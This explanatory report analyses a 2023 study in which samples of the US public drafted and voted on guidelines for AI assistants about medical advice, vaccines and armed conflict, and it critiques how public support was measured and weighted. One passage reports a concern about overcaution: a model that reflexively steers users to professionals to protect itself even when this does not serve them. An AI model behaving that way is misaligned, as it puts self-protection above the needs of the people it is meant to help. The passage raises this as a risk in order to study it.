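# Public support across demographic groups for AI assistant guidelines on medical advice, vaccines and armed conflict

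## The three sets of guidelines and how they were written

In 2023 Konya, Schirch and two colleagues worked with paid samples of the US public to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three sets was about a page of separate instructions, or clauses, on how an assistant should behave when a user raises the subject. The researchers then recruited 1,000 people to vote on each finished set. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports overall support, the share of all participants who backed a set as a whole, of 75% for medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. Bridging support, the researchers' term for the lowest support in any of the groups they compared by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, was 70%, 72% and 75%, respectively.

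### Assistants, preference training and written rules

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, which the developer first trains to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage, the model can continue a hospital leaflet or a post attacking hospitals about equally well. To make it answer questions consistently and usefully, developers use preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that human raters prefer. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly.

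This leaves open what "better" means. When a user writes that their chest hurts, the better answer might be a list of likely causes, a question about whether this is an emergency, or the number for an ambulance. Two sensible raters could choose differently. Companies therefore write guidelines describing what they want, and some now publish these guidelines.

OpenAI published the first version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company has such a document. Outsiders can check whether a surprising answer is a fault or what OpenAI intended, staff in different departments can debate a single text, and testers have a list of behaviours to measure. OpenAI also argues that more capable models will still need such a text, because deciding what is helpful and safe depends on value judgements that intelligence alone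 does not settle. The Model Spec separates hard rules from defaults. Hard rules apply whatever the user asks for, and most are prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build a bomb. Defaults describe how the model behaves without special instructions from the user, who can change them. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because no training can cover every situation.

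Anthropic calls its guidelines a constitution. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, and in training the model picked whichever candidate response best fitted a principle on the list, such as the response that is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long text that explains its reasons (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*). The company expects a model that has learned why a rule exists to handle unforeseen cases better. Claude uses the text to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses, so the wording affects preference training fairly directly. Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice.

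The three sets of guidelines from 2023 belong at that more specific level. They are lists of instructions, mostly without reasons, a form that Anthropic has since moved away from but that still has advantages. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules are more predictable than judgement and make violations easier to spot. Rules also suit public surveys, because it is much easier to ask a thousand people whether they support an instruction than whether they support a disposition to weigh things well.

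### The grant and the team

OpenAI funded the study. In May 2023 its non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. Teams could write their own questions or pick from a list, which included the conditions under which an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice. OpenAI said in advance that the experiments would not bind its decisions, and that it cared less about the specific answers than about better methods for reaching them. The participants who produced the guidelines were therefore helping to test a procedure rather than deciding how ChatGPT would behave.

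Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the ten places, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). In the same update, the company announced a "Collective Alignment" team to incorporate public input into its models.

The winning team's background was as much in peace work as in computing. Andrew Konya is a co-founder of Remesh, the online platform used for the whole study. Lisa Schirch is a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool has advised the UN on opinion research, and Aviv Ovadya runs the AI & Democracy Foundation. Remesh was several years old by then, and in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024) a member of the company's staff mentions the UN and Fortune 500 companies among its users.

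Konya and colleagues based their way of choosing among public views on mediation between hostile parties, which starts by looking for whatever both sides already accept. They also drew on the citizens' assembly, in which a representative panel learns about an issue and discusses it before making recommendations. Assemblies can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the team wanted to achieve some of the same educational effect in a couple of weeks.

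### How a run worked

The basic method was the collective dialogue, a moderated online exchange in which participants read background material, answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. They vote by marking whether they agree with an answer or which of two answers they prefer. Because several hundred people take part, each votes on only a small fraction of the answers, and Remesh estimates the missing votes with a language model combined with a statistical model of how opinions correlate. The level of agreement with any one answer is therefore partly a prediction.

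One question in the vaccine run asked what an assistant should do when there is no medical consensus or when there is widespread debate. Among the replies that Konya and colleagues reproduce, three each drew 55% agreement from the 273 participants. The first said the assistant should rely heavily on sources such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization. The second said it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. The third didn't mention assistants and said that nobody should take the vaccine until proper human studies had taken place. Because these percentages add up to more than 100 for any two replies, some participants must, on these estimates, have agreed both with relying on the CDC and with avoiding the subject. The remaining steps are meant to turn raw replies like these into usable rules.

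Each run had five steps.

For each subject, a first collective dialogue was held to learn the public's views, with 250 people for medical advice and 300 each for vaccines and armed conflict. Participants came from a census-balanced sample, meaning paid volunteers chosen so that their mix on a few characteristics resembled the census. They read about AI assistants and the issue, compared experiences and weighed trade-offs before proposing how an assistant should act. When a dialogue ran live, the moderator could depart from the script to ask about something unexpected.

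Software picked out the replies that did well in every group, not just overall. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, summarised them and turned the summary into clauses. The prompt included two examples of good clauses, one about keeping the highest standards of accuracy and sourcing, the other about helping users engage with political topics without persuading them of a view. The same pipeline then looked for the reply that best justified each clause and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the clause followed from it. The clause's justification score was this rating multiplied by the reply's agreement in the group that agreed with it least. For example, a clause on linking to reputable medical sources had a rating of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.6, so its score was 0.48. A run typically yielded 30 to 40 clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15 by hand.

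The two examples in the prompt favour good sourcing and neutrality, and the finished guidelines emphasise both quite heavily. Participants' replies show that they wanted sources too, so it is hard to tell how much of this emphasis came from them and how much from GPT-4 copying the examples.

The facilitators showed the draft to people they knew with relevant experience. Across the three runs, these included doctors, medical researchers, AI policy specialists, UN personnel and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues about vaccines. They suggested wording changes and pointed out cases the draft had missed.

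The public revision stage began with a second dialogue, again of 250 or 300 people, in which participants reviewed the new version section by section. They wrote down their concerns and suggested improvements, and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The facilitators then revised the text again and collected the reasons most participants agreed with into a short "citizens' statement".

The final vote took place in a third dialogue, for which the team recruited 1,000 people per set. Participants read the background material, the guidelines and the citizens' statement, then voted on each clause and on the set as a whole. The team also had GPT-4 compare each clause with each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 rated none of the pairs as conflicting and 13 to 27% as consistent. This is a weak test because the clause and the right were unrelated in most pairs.

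| Set of guidelines | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Final vote | Cost of recruiting | Clauses in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | $12,000 | 11 |
| Wars and conflicts | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,651 | 15 |
| Vaccine information | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,544 | 12 |

The participant numbers count everyone recruited, about 90% of whom finished their dialogue. Each run took about two weeks and gathered around 5,000 written replies and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 60 votes per person. The team's speaker said at a demonstration day in September 2023 that a comparable process might take six months in a peacekeeping setting, according to the transcript OpenAI posted, *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023).

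Konya and colleagues put the cost of a run at about $10,000, but their breakdown covers only the recruiting of participants, whom they paid $12 to $15 an hour. It leaves out the facilitators' and experts' time and the use of Remesh. The price of a citizens' assembly normally includes staff and organisation, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. The process is still cheap, but its cost advantage is smaller than the headline comparison implies.

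### One clause from start to finish

In the medical run, for example, the first draft included an instruction to offer options "based on scientific research from trusted sources". Hardly anyone would object to that, but it gives an assistant very little guidance. People trust different sources, such as a national medical society or a family doctor with a large following online.

In a comment quoted by Konya and colleagues, a doctor who reviewed the draft asked for guidance on choosing the best sources and sketched the ranking that medicine already uses. The team turned the comment into a new clause. The assistant should put the guidelines of medical societies first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many earlier studies), single randomised controlled trials, observational studies (in which researchers watch what happens without assigning any treatment) and, last, doctors'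 opinions.

The final version keeps the phrase "trusted sources" in a clause under which the assistant should now answer general medical questions with a range of information and links, without giving diagnoses or treatment advice. The ranking comes directly after this clause. In the public vote, the ranking received 64% support, one of the lowest figures in the medical set.

The vaccine guidelines contain the same five-step ranking of sources, with a short explanation of why medical societies come first. Two other clauses in that set, on the possible harms of vaccines and on related health questions, use the ranking to define a trusted source. Doctors' brief comments about general medical advice therefore determined which evidence an assistant should prefer on a much more divisive subject. This outcome is reasonable, and probably better than the first dialogue would have produced alone,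 but it means that experts proposed one of the most consequential instructions in the vaccine set and the public only accepted it.

### What people voted on

The guidelines on medical advice came first, and the team chose vaccines and armed conflict partly in response to them. According to OpenAI's transcript of the demonstration day, the team's speaker wondered whether support had held up across groups only because medical advice does not divide the political parties much. He said the next subjects would be as contentious as possible.

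Much of the medical set concerns emergencies. If the assistant cannot tell whether a user is in danger, it should ask at once. If the danger is real, it should help the user call emergency services before doing anything else. It should not suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging them to call. It should always make clear that it is not a qualified professional and can be wrong.

The vaccine set is more about whom to believe. Where a drug company and the medical journals contradict each other, the assistant should side with the journals. Where there is no medical consensus, it should lay out evidence from several perspectives without claiming a definitive answer. The instruction to always suggest seeing a medical professional was among the most popular in any of the three sets. Anthropic has since raised a doubt about rules of this type. Askell and colleagues describe a model that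 learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. They suggest it may also learn, more generally, that covering itself matters more than the user's needs. They present this as a risk and give no measurements, and their example is emotional support, not vaccines. A vote on the wording would still be unlikely to bring out this kind of objection.

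Under the guidelines on wars and conflicts, the assistant should prefer international news agencies such as Reuters to social media and politically affiliated outlets. It should direct people in war zones to food, water and shelter. It should refuse to write persuasive arguments that justify violence or dehumanise a group, even if the user asks for arguments on both sides.

Unlike most clauses in the three sets, that last refusal addresses what happens when a user wants something else. Most don't specify whether they are hard rules or defaults, a distinction that OpenAI later made central to much of the Model Spec. For example, a user with a medical degree might reasonably ask the assistant to stop repeating that it is not a doctor, but the medical guidelines use the word "always" and don't provide for her request.

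## What a participant's yes means

At the end of the medical run, participants could say that they supported the guidelines, that they did not, or that they were unsure. Konya and colleagues break these answers down by attitude to AI, and combining the groups gives about 75% yes, 13% unsure and 12% no. Overall support counts only the yes answers. This is a modest and fairly clear measure, because each yes means that a person read the set of guidelines and supported it when asked about it on its own.

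Someone who says yes to a set of rules might have preferred another set that she wasn't shown. She might also like the rules for her own use but doubt that they suit everybody. Conversely, a nurse could want franker answers for herself and still accept a cautious rule for the public. A participant may also have thought carefully before saying yes or decided in thirty seconds. A company that wants to cite public backing for its rules therefore needs separate evidence that people prefer these rules to the alternatives, accept them as common rules, and know what they are accepting.

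### The whole and its parts

Participants also voted on every clause separately. Clause support ranged from 63 to 95%, and the averages below follow from the published figures.

| Set of guidelines | Lowest clause support | Highest clause support | Average clause support | Overall support | Clauses the average participant did not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 63% | 81% | 72% | 75% | 3.0 of 11 |
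| Wars and conflicts | 76% | 94% | 85% | 81% | 2.2 of 15 |
| Vaccine information | 64% | 95% | 82% | 78% | 2.1 of 12 |

The medical set as a whole got slightly more support than its typical clause, while the vaccine and armed conflict sets got slightly less than theirs, so overall support is not just an average of support for the individual clauses.

The eleven clauses in the medical set had, in order, 74, 67, 79, 65, 76, 72, 81, 63, 64, 80 and 75% support. These percentages add up to 796, so participants on average supported just under eight clauses and answered no or unsure to about three.

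The percentages alone don't show how many participants supported all eleven clauses, because they don't show whether the same people said yes each time, but they do set limits. The share is at most 63%, the support for the least popular clause. The lower limit depends on how far each clause fell short of unanimous support. The first fell short by 26 percentage points, the second by 33, and all eleven by a total of 304. If the total were below 100, some participants must have supported every clause, because there would be fewer missing votes than participants. A total of 304 is enough for every participant to have not supported three clauses, so the share could be zero. In general, if *n* clauses have support *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, written as fractions, the share supporting all of them is at least *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest *p*.

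The share of participants who supported all eleven clauses could be anywhere from 0 to 63%. If votes on different clauses were unrelated, it would be only about 3%. People who like one clause tend to like others, so the true figure is higher, but it would reach 63% only if everyone who backed the least popular clause also backed the other ten.

While only 25% of participants did not support the set, 37% did not support its least popular clause, which rules out diagnoses and treatment advice. At least 12% therefore backed the set without backing a rule that would govern a large share of ordinary health questions. That isn't irrational, since people vote for party programmes on the same basis. But the 75% who supported the set were judging it on balance, so a developer can't quote that figure as support for any particular instruction.

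Political theorists have long known that votes on parts and votes on wholes can come apart. Suppose five people vote on three clauses:

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Supports most clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | no | yes | no |
| Dev | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eve | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every clause passes by three votes to two, yet Ann, Ben and Carla, who make up a majority, are each outvoted on two of the three clauses. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. If each person backs the set as a whole only when they agree with most of it, the set fails by three votes to two, although every clause in it passed. If every yes and no were swapped, the set would pass although a majority rejects each of its clauses. Theorists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after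 Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties who objected to making voters accept a programme as a bundle.

Ostrogorski's paradox did not arise in any of the three runs, because majorities backed both the sets and all their clauses. Anscombe's paradox would require a majority of participants to be on the losing side of most clauses, which in the medical set means withholding support from at least six of the eleven. Per hundred participants, the medical clauses fell a combined 304 votes short of full support, enough for about fifty people to have withheld support from six each. The same calculation gives at most 28% of participants for wars and conflicts and 31% for vaccines. The paradox is therefore barely possible for the medical set, but about a quarter of all participants would have had to back the set while withholding support from most of its clauses, which seems very unlikely.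 The paradoxes matter more when a company later takes a few clauses out of a set or adds its own, because the earlier vote on the whole set doesn't carry over to the new one.

Support for a clause also depends on more than its content. Each set opens with a statement that the guidelines should be regularly updated as new issues arise, which 74% supported in the medical set, 88% in the vaccine set and 92% in the set on wars and conflicts. The medical clause on admitting that the assistant is not a doctor got 81%, and a similar clause in the vaccine set got 95%. The ranking of medical sources got 64% in the medical set and 73% in the vaccine set. Support in the medical set was 9 to 18 points lower in these comparisons, which is too large a gap to put down to chance in samples of about 1,000. The wording differs slightly between sets, as do the subject and the participants, and their effects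 can't be separated. A ten-point difference between clauses from different sets is therefore weak evidence of which instruction the public prefers.

### A ballot with one option

In the final dialogue, participants saw only one set of guidelines and couldn't compare it with a stricter or looser set, with the way assistants already behaved, or with leaving the matter to the company. In earlier dialogues, participants chose between pairs of replies, so the platform could have handled a comparison.

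Many other sets of clauses might also have passed. The facilitators kept 7 to 15 of some 30 to 40 drafted clauses, all based on popular replies. There are more than 400 million ways to choose 11 clauses from 35. Most of these sets would differ in small ways, but some would surely be stricter about diagnosis or more relaxed about disclaimers, and a majority might well have said yes to those too.

A larger exercise from the same autumn shows how much the form of the question can change the result. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a weekend of online discussion with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports what participants thought before and after the discussion.

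Participants rated each proposal about sources separately. After the weekend, 65% of the Americans approved of chatbots relying primarily on globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization, and 59% approved of chatbots relying primarily on organisations in the user's own country. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% approved of both, although a chatbot can't rely primarily on both when they disagree.

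Participants had to pick one answer on how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. Among the Americans, 39% chose a single notice at registration, 37% periodic reminders, 19% a reminder with every response, and 3% none at all. No option won a majority in any of the four countries. If participants had voted yes or no on each rule separately, two or three of the rules could easily have passed.

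Similarly, the 81% who supported the clause requiring an assistant to always say it has no medical qualifications were not offered a milder version. In the forum, a reminder in every response that the assistant is a bot was at first the Americans' most popular option, at 34%, but it lost almost half its support over the weekend. A reminder that the assistant is not a doctor may deserve more repetition, but it would still be unwise to assume that participants would have preferred "always" to "once, at the start".

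Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on rival sets of rules in *Beyond Preferences*. They used language models to distil two lists of ten principles from what people had written or chosen. One list drew only on which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and its principles were mostly about style, such as answering directly, using a clear structure and giving detail. The other also drew on the reasons people gave for such preferences and on their general statements of what AI should be like. It included principles on accuracy, impartiality and avoiding harm.

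Fifty US participants rated individual principles from both lists without seeing either list as a whole. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, the stylistic principles averaged 4.57 and the others 4.44, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Another 51 participants saw the two complete lists side by side, and 41 preferred the broader one, while 10 preferred the stylistic one. The samples are small, but a four-to-one margin is hard to dismiss. People seem to have noticed what a list lacked only when they could compare it with another. "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user" is unobjectionable on its own, but a list made up entirely of such principles doesn't address false or harmful information. Similarly, high support for every clause of the medical guidelines can't show that nothing important was missing from them.

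Bell and colleagues' method ends with a software-scored list, and they warn that the scores do not express anyone's support. They want the people affected to discuss and ratify the result. Konya and colleagues had already addressed this weakness by putting the 2023 guidelines to a public vote at the end. That vote of 1,000 people has limits, but it is much better evidence of agreement than a computed proxy.

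### Agreeing out of habit

Survey researchers also worry about acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness, haste or a feeling that there must be some truth in it. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. Nearly as many people in a comparable group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals.

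People also answer questions on which they had no opinion until someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are of this sort, because the same people gave such different answers when they were interviewed again. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and roughly a third offered a view. Later researchers, especially John Zaller, argued that people do have relevant beliefs, often conflicting ones, and build an answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. If they are right, an answer reflects real beliefs, but a reminder of something else could have changed it.

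Acquiescence can't fully explain the support for the three sets, since participants told the clauses apart. In the vaccine run, the same sample gave one clause 64% support and another 95%. Some people who had no view will also have chosen "unsure". But guidelines like these are easy to agree with. One clause ranks meta-analyses above single randomised trials, a judgement most people have never had to make, and words like "trustworthy" in its heading suggest the answer.

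A simple check would have been to ask half the participants to vote on the clause against giving a diagnosis, and the other half to vote on an opposite clause, which tells the assistant to name the most likely diagnosis and say how sure it is. If 63% backed the first clause and 30% the second, the 63% would be strong evidence that participants favored the rule against diagnosis. If 55% backed the second, it would be very weak evidence of that.

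### How informed the answers were

Konya and colleagues respond to the problem of opinions formed on the spot by describing their guidelines as reflecting informed public will. They gave participants background material and the citizens' statement, and looked for signs that people had changed their minds. In some of the first and second dialogues, they asked at the start and end whether the public has useful insights into how assistants should answer difficult questions, and the share saying yes rose every time. In the final dialogues, they asked about support for the guidelines before and after participants went through the clauses, and support also rose every time.

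The paper calls the rise in support between the two questions basic evidence that deliberation changed people's views. That is a generous reading of the final dialogues, because participants evaluated the clauses one by one between the questions. Some may well have found the details more reassuring than their first impression. But someone who has just approved nine clauses out of eleven may also feel odd refusing the whole set, whether or not she learned anything. The plan for the final dialogue puts the question about the whole set after the clauses, so the headline figures of 75 to 81% appear to come from the second question, when support was higher.

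Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether participants changed their answers because they learned something or because they were asked twice. Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, addresses this problem, and the Meta forum used it. The organisers poll a sample, give participants balanced material and time to talk, and poll them again. In the forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefings, and each proposal came with arguments on both sides. Participants met in small groups by video, drafted questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without the briefings or discussions.

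On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell by about 1 point, from 5.1 to 4.2. Support also fell by nearly 0.4 in the control group, which had no briefing or discussion, so the weekend accounts for only about 0.6 of the drop. The American control group's support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows rose by 0.4, more than it rose among those who deliberated. Across 36 proposals, the shift among American participants differed significantly from the control group's on only four, and about two such differences would be expected by chance.

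One could conclude that even a weekend of serious discussion changes little, so the 2023 guidelines lost little by going without one. Chang and colleagues instead treat an opinion that survives a weekend of counter-arguments as a considered judgement, whether or not it has moved. That view has some merit, but an opinion may also survive because its holder wasn't listening. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because 393 of the 968 Americans invited to the weekend took part, and they were presumably the keener ones.

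The forum also tested participants' knowledge of chatbots. The share of Americans who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state something false as if it were fact) rose from 34 to 50%, and the share who could pick the accurate description of how chatbots work rose from 30 to 37%. Despite these gains, most participants still could not identify how chatbots work. Konya and colleagues report no comparable test, and their participants had much less time. People can judge a rule about emergency calls without knowing how a language model works, but that knowledge matters more for a rule that depends on what an assistant can reliably do, such as recognising that a user is in danger.

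### Choices the participants did not make

What participants learned and saw depended on a handful of facilitators, who chose the clauses, found experts among people they knew, and wrote the background material. Every participant got the same material, regardless of how much they already knew. The facilitators looked for clauses that were varied, coherent and well supported by participants' replies, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. None of this suggests bad faith, and somebody has to make these choices. But a different team with different contacts could have produced a noticeably different set of medical clauses, and that set might also have received 75% support from the public.

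Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process depends on the facilitators' competence and judgement, and that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage its legitimacy. They propose standardising the facilitators' steps, through automation where possible and a detailed guide where not, with oversight of the facilitators and full transparency about what they did. For the background material, they suggest longer sessions with expert questions and answers, or chatbots that adapt explanations to each person. They add that many existing ways of making such decisions have far more limitations, which is fair if the comparison is with a few employees writing the rules in private.

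Standardising would reduce arbitrariness more than bias. A guide requiring every facilitator to pick the eleven best-justified clauses would replace each facilitator's taste with that of whoever defined "best-justified". The forum's panels of competing experts are a more promising safeguard, because they don't require anyone to be neutral. Recruiting is also cheap enough for two teams to run the whole process separately on the same subject, which would be a useful test. If they arrived at similar guidelines, that would suggest the facilitators' choices matter less than they seem to.

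### A rule for oneself and a rule for everyone

People can disagree with a rule and still accept it as the common one, because it came from a fair procedure or because they see why others want it. Konya and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they asked participants about the process. In the final dialogues, 82% said they would trust it to produce guidelines that reflect informed public consensus. Average support for the three sets of guidelines was 78%, so at least a few people trusted the process without supporting the guidelines. Participants were told before the question that the process was designed to produce guidelines reflecting such a consensus, which probably raised the trust figure somewhat.

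Bell and colleagues asked the participants who compared the two lists which they preferred for themselves and then which they preferred for governing AI used by the US population. The answers were almost identical, at 41 to 10 for the first question and 40 to 10 with one tie for the second. Participants who rated single principles scored their own agreement slightly higher than the principles' suitability for the whole population, by about a tenth of a point or less.

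Participants' reasons changed more than their answers. Of the 51 participants, 7 mentioned fairness when asked about themselves and 13 when asked about the country, while mentions of tone fell from 9 to 5. Safety and ethics also came up more often when the question was about the country, and factual accuracy was the most common reason for both questions. So people seem to take a different point of view when choosing for everybody, even if they arrive at the same list.

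The close agreement between the two answers is mildly reassuring for the 2023 guidelines, which relied on a single question. But participants answered the two questions one after the other, which encourages consistency, and the principles were very mild. Hardly anyone wants an assistant that is friendly to them but rude to others, for example. The two answers could differ more on the clause against writing persuasive arguments for violence. A historian might find such arguments useful in her own work but not want every user to have them on request. Another participant might object to the refusal on principle but never intend to ask for such arguments. If both said yes to the guidelines on wars and conflicts, the vote would count them as agreeing.

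## Whose answers were counted

Everyone who voted on the three sets of guidelines came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid online studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, put its active US membership at about 102,000, or fewer than one in 2,000 American adults. A vote of 1,000 members is good evidence about the US public only if members feel much the same about AI assistants as people who would never sign up. The figures Konya and colleagues publish suggest that the two groups' views differ somewhat.

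### Balanced samples and random samples

A sample is representative if the people in it resemble the population in whatever affects their answers. The classic method is to pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, so that each person has a known chance of selection. A random sample tends to match the population on age and sex, and also on characteristics nobody thought to measure, such as patience or distrust of doctors. Random selection also lets statisticians calculate how far a result is likely to be from the truth.

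Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its survey panel offline from random samples of home addresses, and nobody can join by volunteering. Many people refuse to join, so Pew still has to correct its results. Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* compares opt-in sources with panels recruited this way, including its own. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for a survey of 3,488 panel members.

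In an opt-in panel, people volunteer and the firm then fills quotas from whoever is available. Jerit and Barabas (2023) note that firms may also use software to match willing members to surveys they are likely to qualify for. Prolific describes its standard US sample as 50 subgroups, one for each combination of five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes, with places allocated in proportion to the census. A white man of 30 fills one of the places for white men in his age bracket, but the quotas don't ensure that he resembles other such men in schooling, religion or opinion of AI.

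Who is sampled matters particularly in surveys about AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared how a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one answered the same questions about AI in 2024. The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than the national sample. The comparison isn't perfect, because the national sample also came from commercial panels, with extra quotas for education and income.

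Opt-in samples can still be accurate. A task force of American survey researchers, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, concluded in 2013 that such samples had often done well in election polling, although the evidence was less clear in other fields. Election pollsters can check their methods against the result of each election and correct them. Nobody has held a national vote on guidelines for AI assistants, so the 2023 figures can't be checked in the same way.

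### How the samples differed from the country

Konya and colleagues compare each final sample with outside benchmarks. The samples were within about five points of the benchmarks on age, sex and party, but differed much more on several other characteristics.

| Share of participants (%) | Benchmark | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
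| High school as highest schooling | 28 | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| No religion | 24 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Protestant | 46 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10 | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52 | 26 | 26 | 24 |

Hispanic people made up only 7% of participants in each of the three votes, or about 70 people, which is 12 points below their share in the census. If the team used Prolific's standard quotas, the reason may be that those quotas have five ethnic groups while the comparison with the census has six. Konya and colleagues wanted at least 100 people in every group they compared, and they report support by race only for White, Black and "other" participants. The published results therefore can't show what Hispanic Americans, nearly a fifth of the population, thought of any of the guidelines.

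The sample has 21 to 24 points too many people whose highest schooling was high school, which is odd because Prolific's members tend to be more educated than average. Part of the excess may come from the labels. The table has no line for people who attended college without finishing, who are numerous in the United States. The 45% benchmark for "College/Bachelors degree" is too high to cover graduates alone, so it probably includes them, but on Prolific they might well have chosen "High school or GED" as the highest level completed. The shortage of people who never went beyond middle school, 1% of the sample against 10% in the benchmark, is harder to explain.

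The share of respondents with no religion was 15 to 17 points above the benchmark. The table lists the US census as the source of the religious benchmarks, but the census has no question about religion, so they must come from another survey.

The largest gap is in attitudes toward AI. People more concerned than excited about AI made up about a quarter of each sample, 26 to 28 points below Pew's figure of 52% for the summer of 2023. People who take paid studies on a computer are, unsurprisingly, more comfortable with AI than the average American, but this is a drawback when the question is how AI should behave.

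### Reweighting the medical vote

Support for the medical advice guidelines varied widely with attitude to AI. Among people who were more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported the guidelines, compared with 78% of those who felt both equally and 54% of those who were more concerned. Konya and colleagues did not include attitude to AI among the groups they used to calculate bridging support. Including it would have lowered the bridging figure for medical advice from 70% to 54%.

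Overall support is the average of these three percentages, with each counted in proportion to its share of the sample:

0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54 ≈ 75

Reweighting replaces the sample's shares with those of the population. Pew's 2023 shares were 10, 36 and 52%, with 2% giving no answer. Dividing by 98 makes them add up to 100%, and the sum becomes:

0.102 × 87 + 0.367 × 78 + 0.531 × 54 ≈ 66

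| Attitude to AI | Support for the medical guidelines (%) | Share of the medical sample (%) | Pew 2023, rescaled (%) | Pew June 2026, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited | 87 | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 78 | 43 | 37 | 38 |
| More concerned | 54 | 26 | 53 | 53 |
| **Overall support** | | **75** | **66** | **66** |

The same calculation for the other answers raises the share of opponents from 12 to 18% and the share of unsure participants from 13 to 16%. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to 10% lower than measured. They probably left out the rescaling, because without it the calculation gives 65%, ten points below the original figure.

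The estimate depends on three assumptions: Pew's figures are accurate, attitudes have not changed since Pew's survey, and attitude to AI is the only characteristic that needs correcting. The first two are fairly safe, since Pew used a random sample and surveyed people from 31 July to 6 August 2023, within a few months of the votes.

The third is false, but for medical advice the other skews partly work in the opposite direction. Non-religious participants were overrepresented, and 70% of them supported the medical guidelines, compared with 78% of Christians. Correcting for religion alone would therefore raise overall support by one or two points, as would correcting for education alone. These corrections overlap, so they can't be added to the correction for attitude, but support would probably still be well below 75%.

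The calculation also depends on a fourth assumption, that worried people on Prolific voted as worried people elsewhere would have. They may not have, since some people who are concerned about AI will still spend half an hour discussing it online for pay, while others won't use a chatbot at all. Even 66% is too high if those who avoid chatbots like the guidelines less, but it is too low if they welcome any rule that restrains an assistant.

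A majority for the medical guidelines is nevertheless fairly secure. Support was 54% even among the most worried participants, so no change in the mix of attitudes can push the overall figure below that. A different mix can, however, increase the share of people who did not support the guidelines from one in four to one in three.

Konya and colleagues don't break down support by attitude for the guidelines on vaccines or on wars and conflicts. Those samples had nearly the same skew as the medical advice sample, so if attitude mattered as much, support would fall by eight or nine points, to about 69% for vaccines and 73% for wars and conflicts. But the gap between worried and excited participants could easily have been different on those subjects.

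Pew's newest figures barely change the result for medical advice. In June 2026, 9% of Americans were more excited, 37% felt both equally and 52% were more concerned, which again gives about 66%. But this combines new attitudes with votes from 2023, and it assumes that worried people today would judge the guidelines as worried people did then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that since 2023 concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A new vote would therefore need to correct for age and attitude together.

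### Correcting for several things at once

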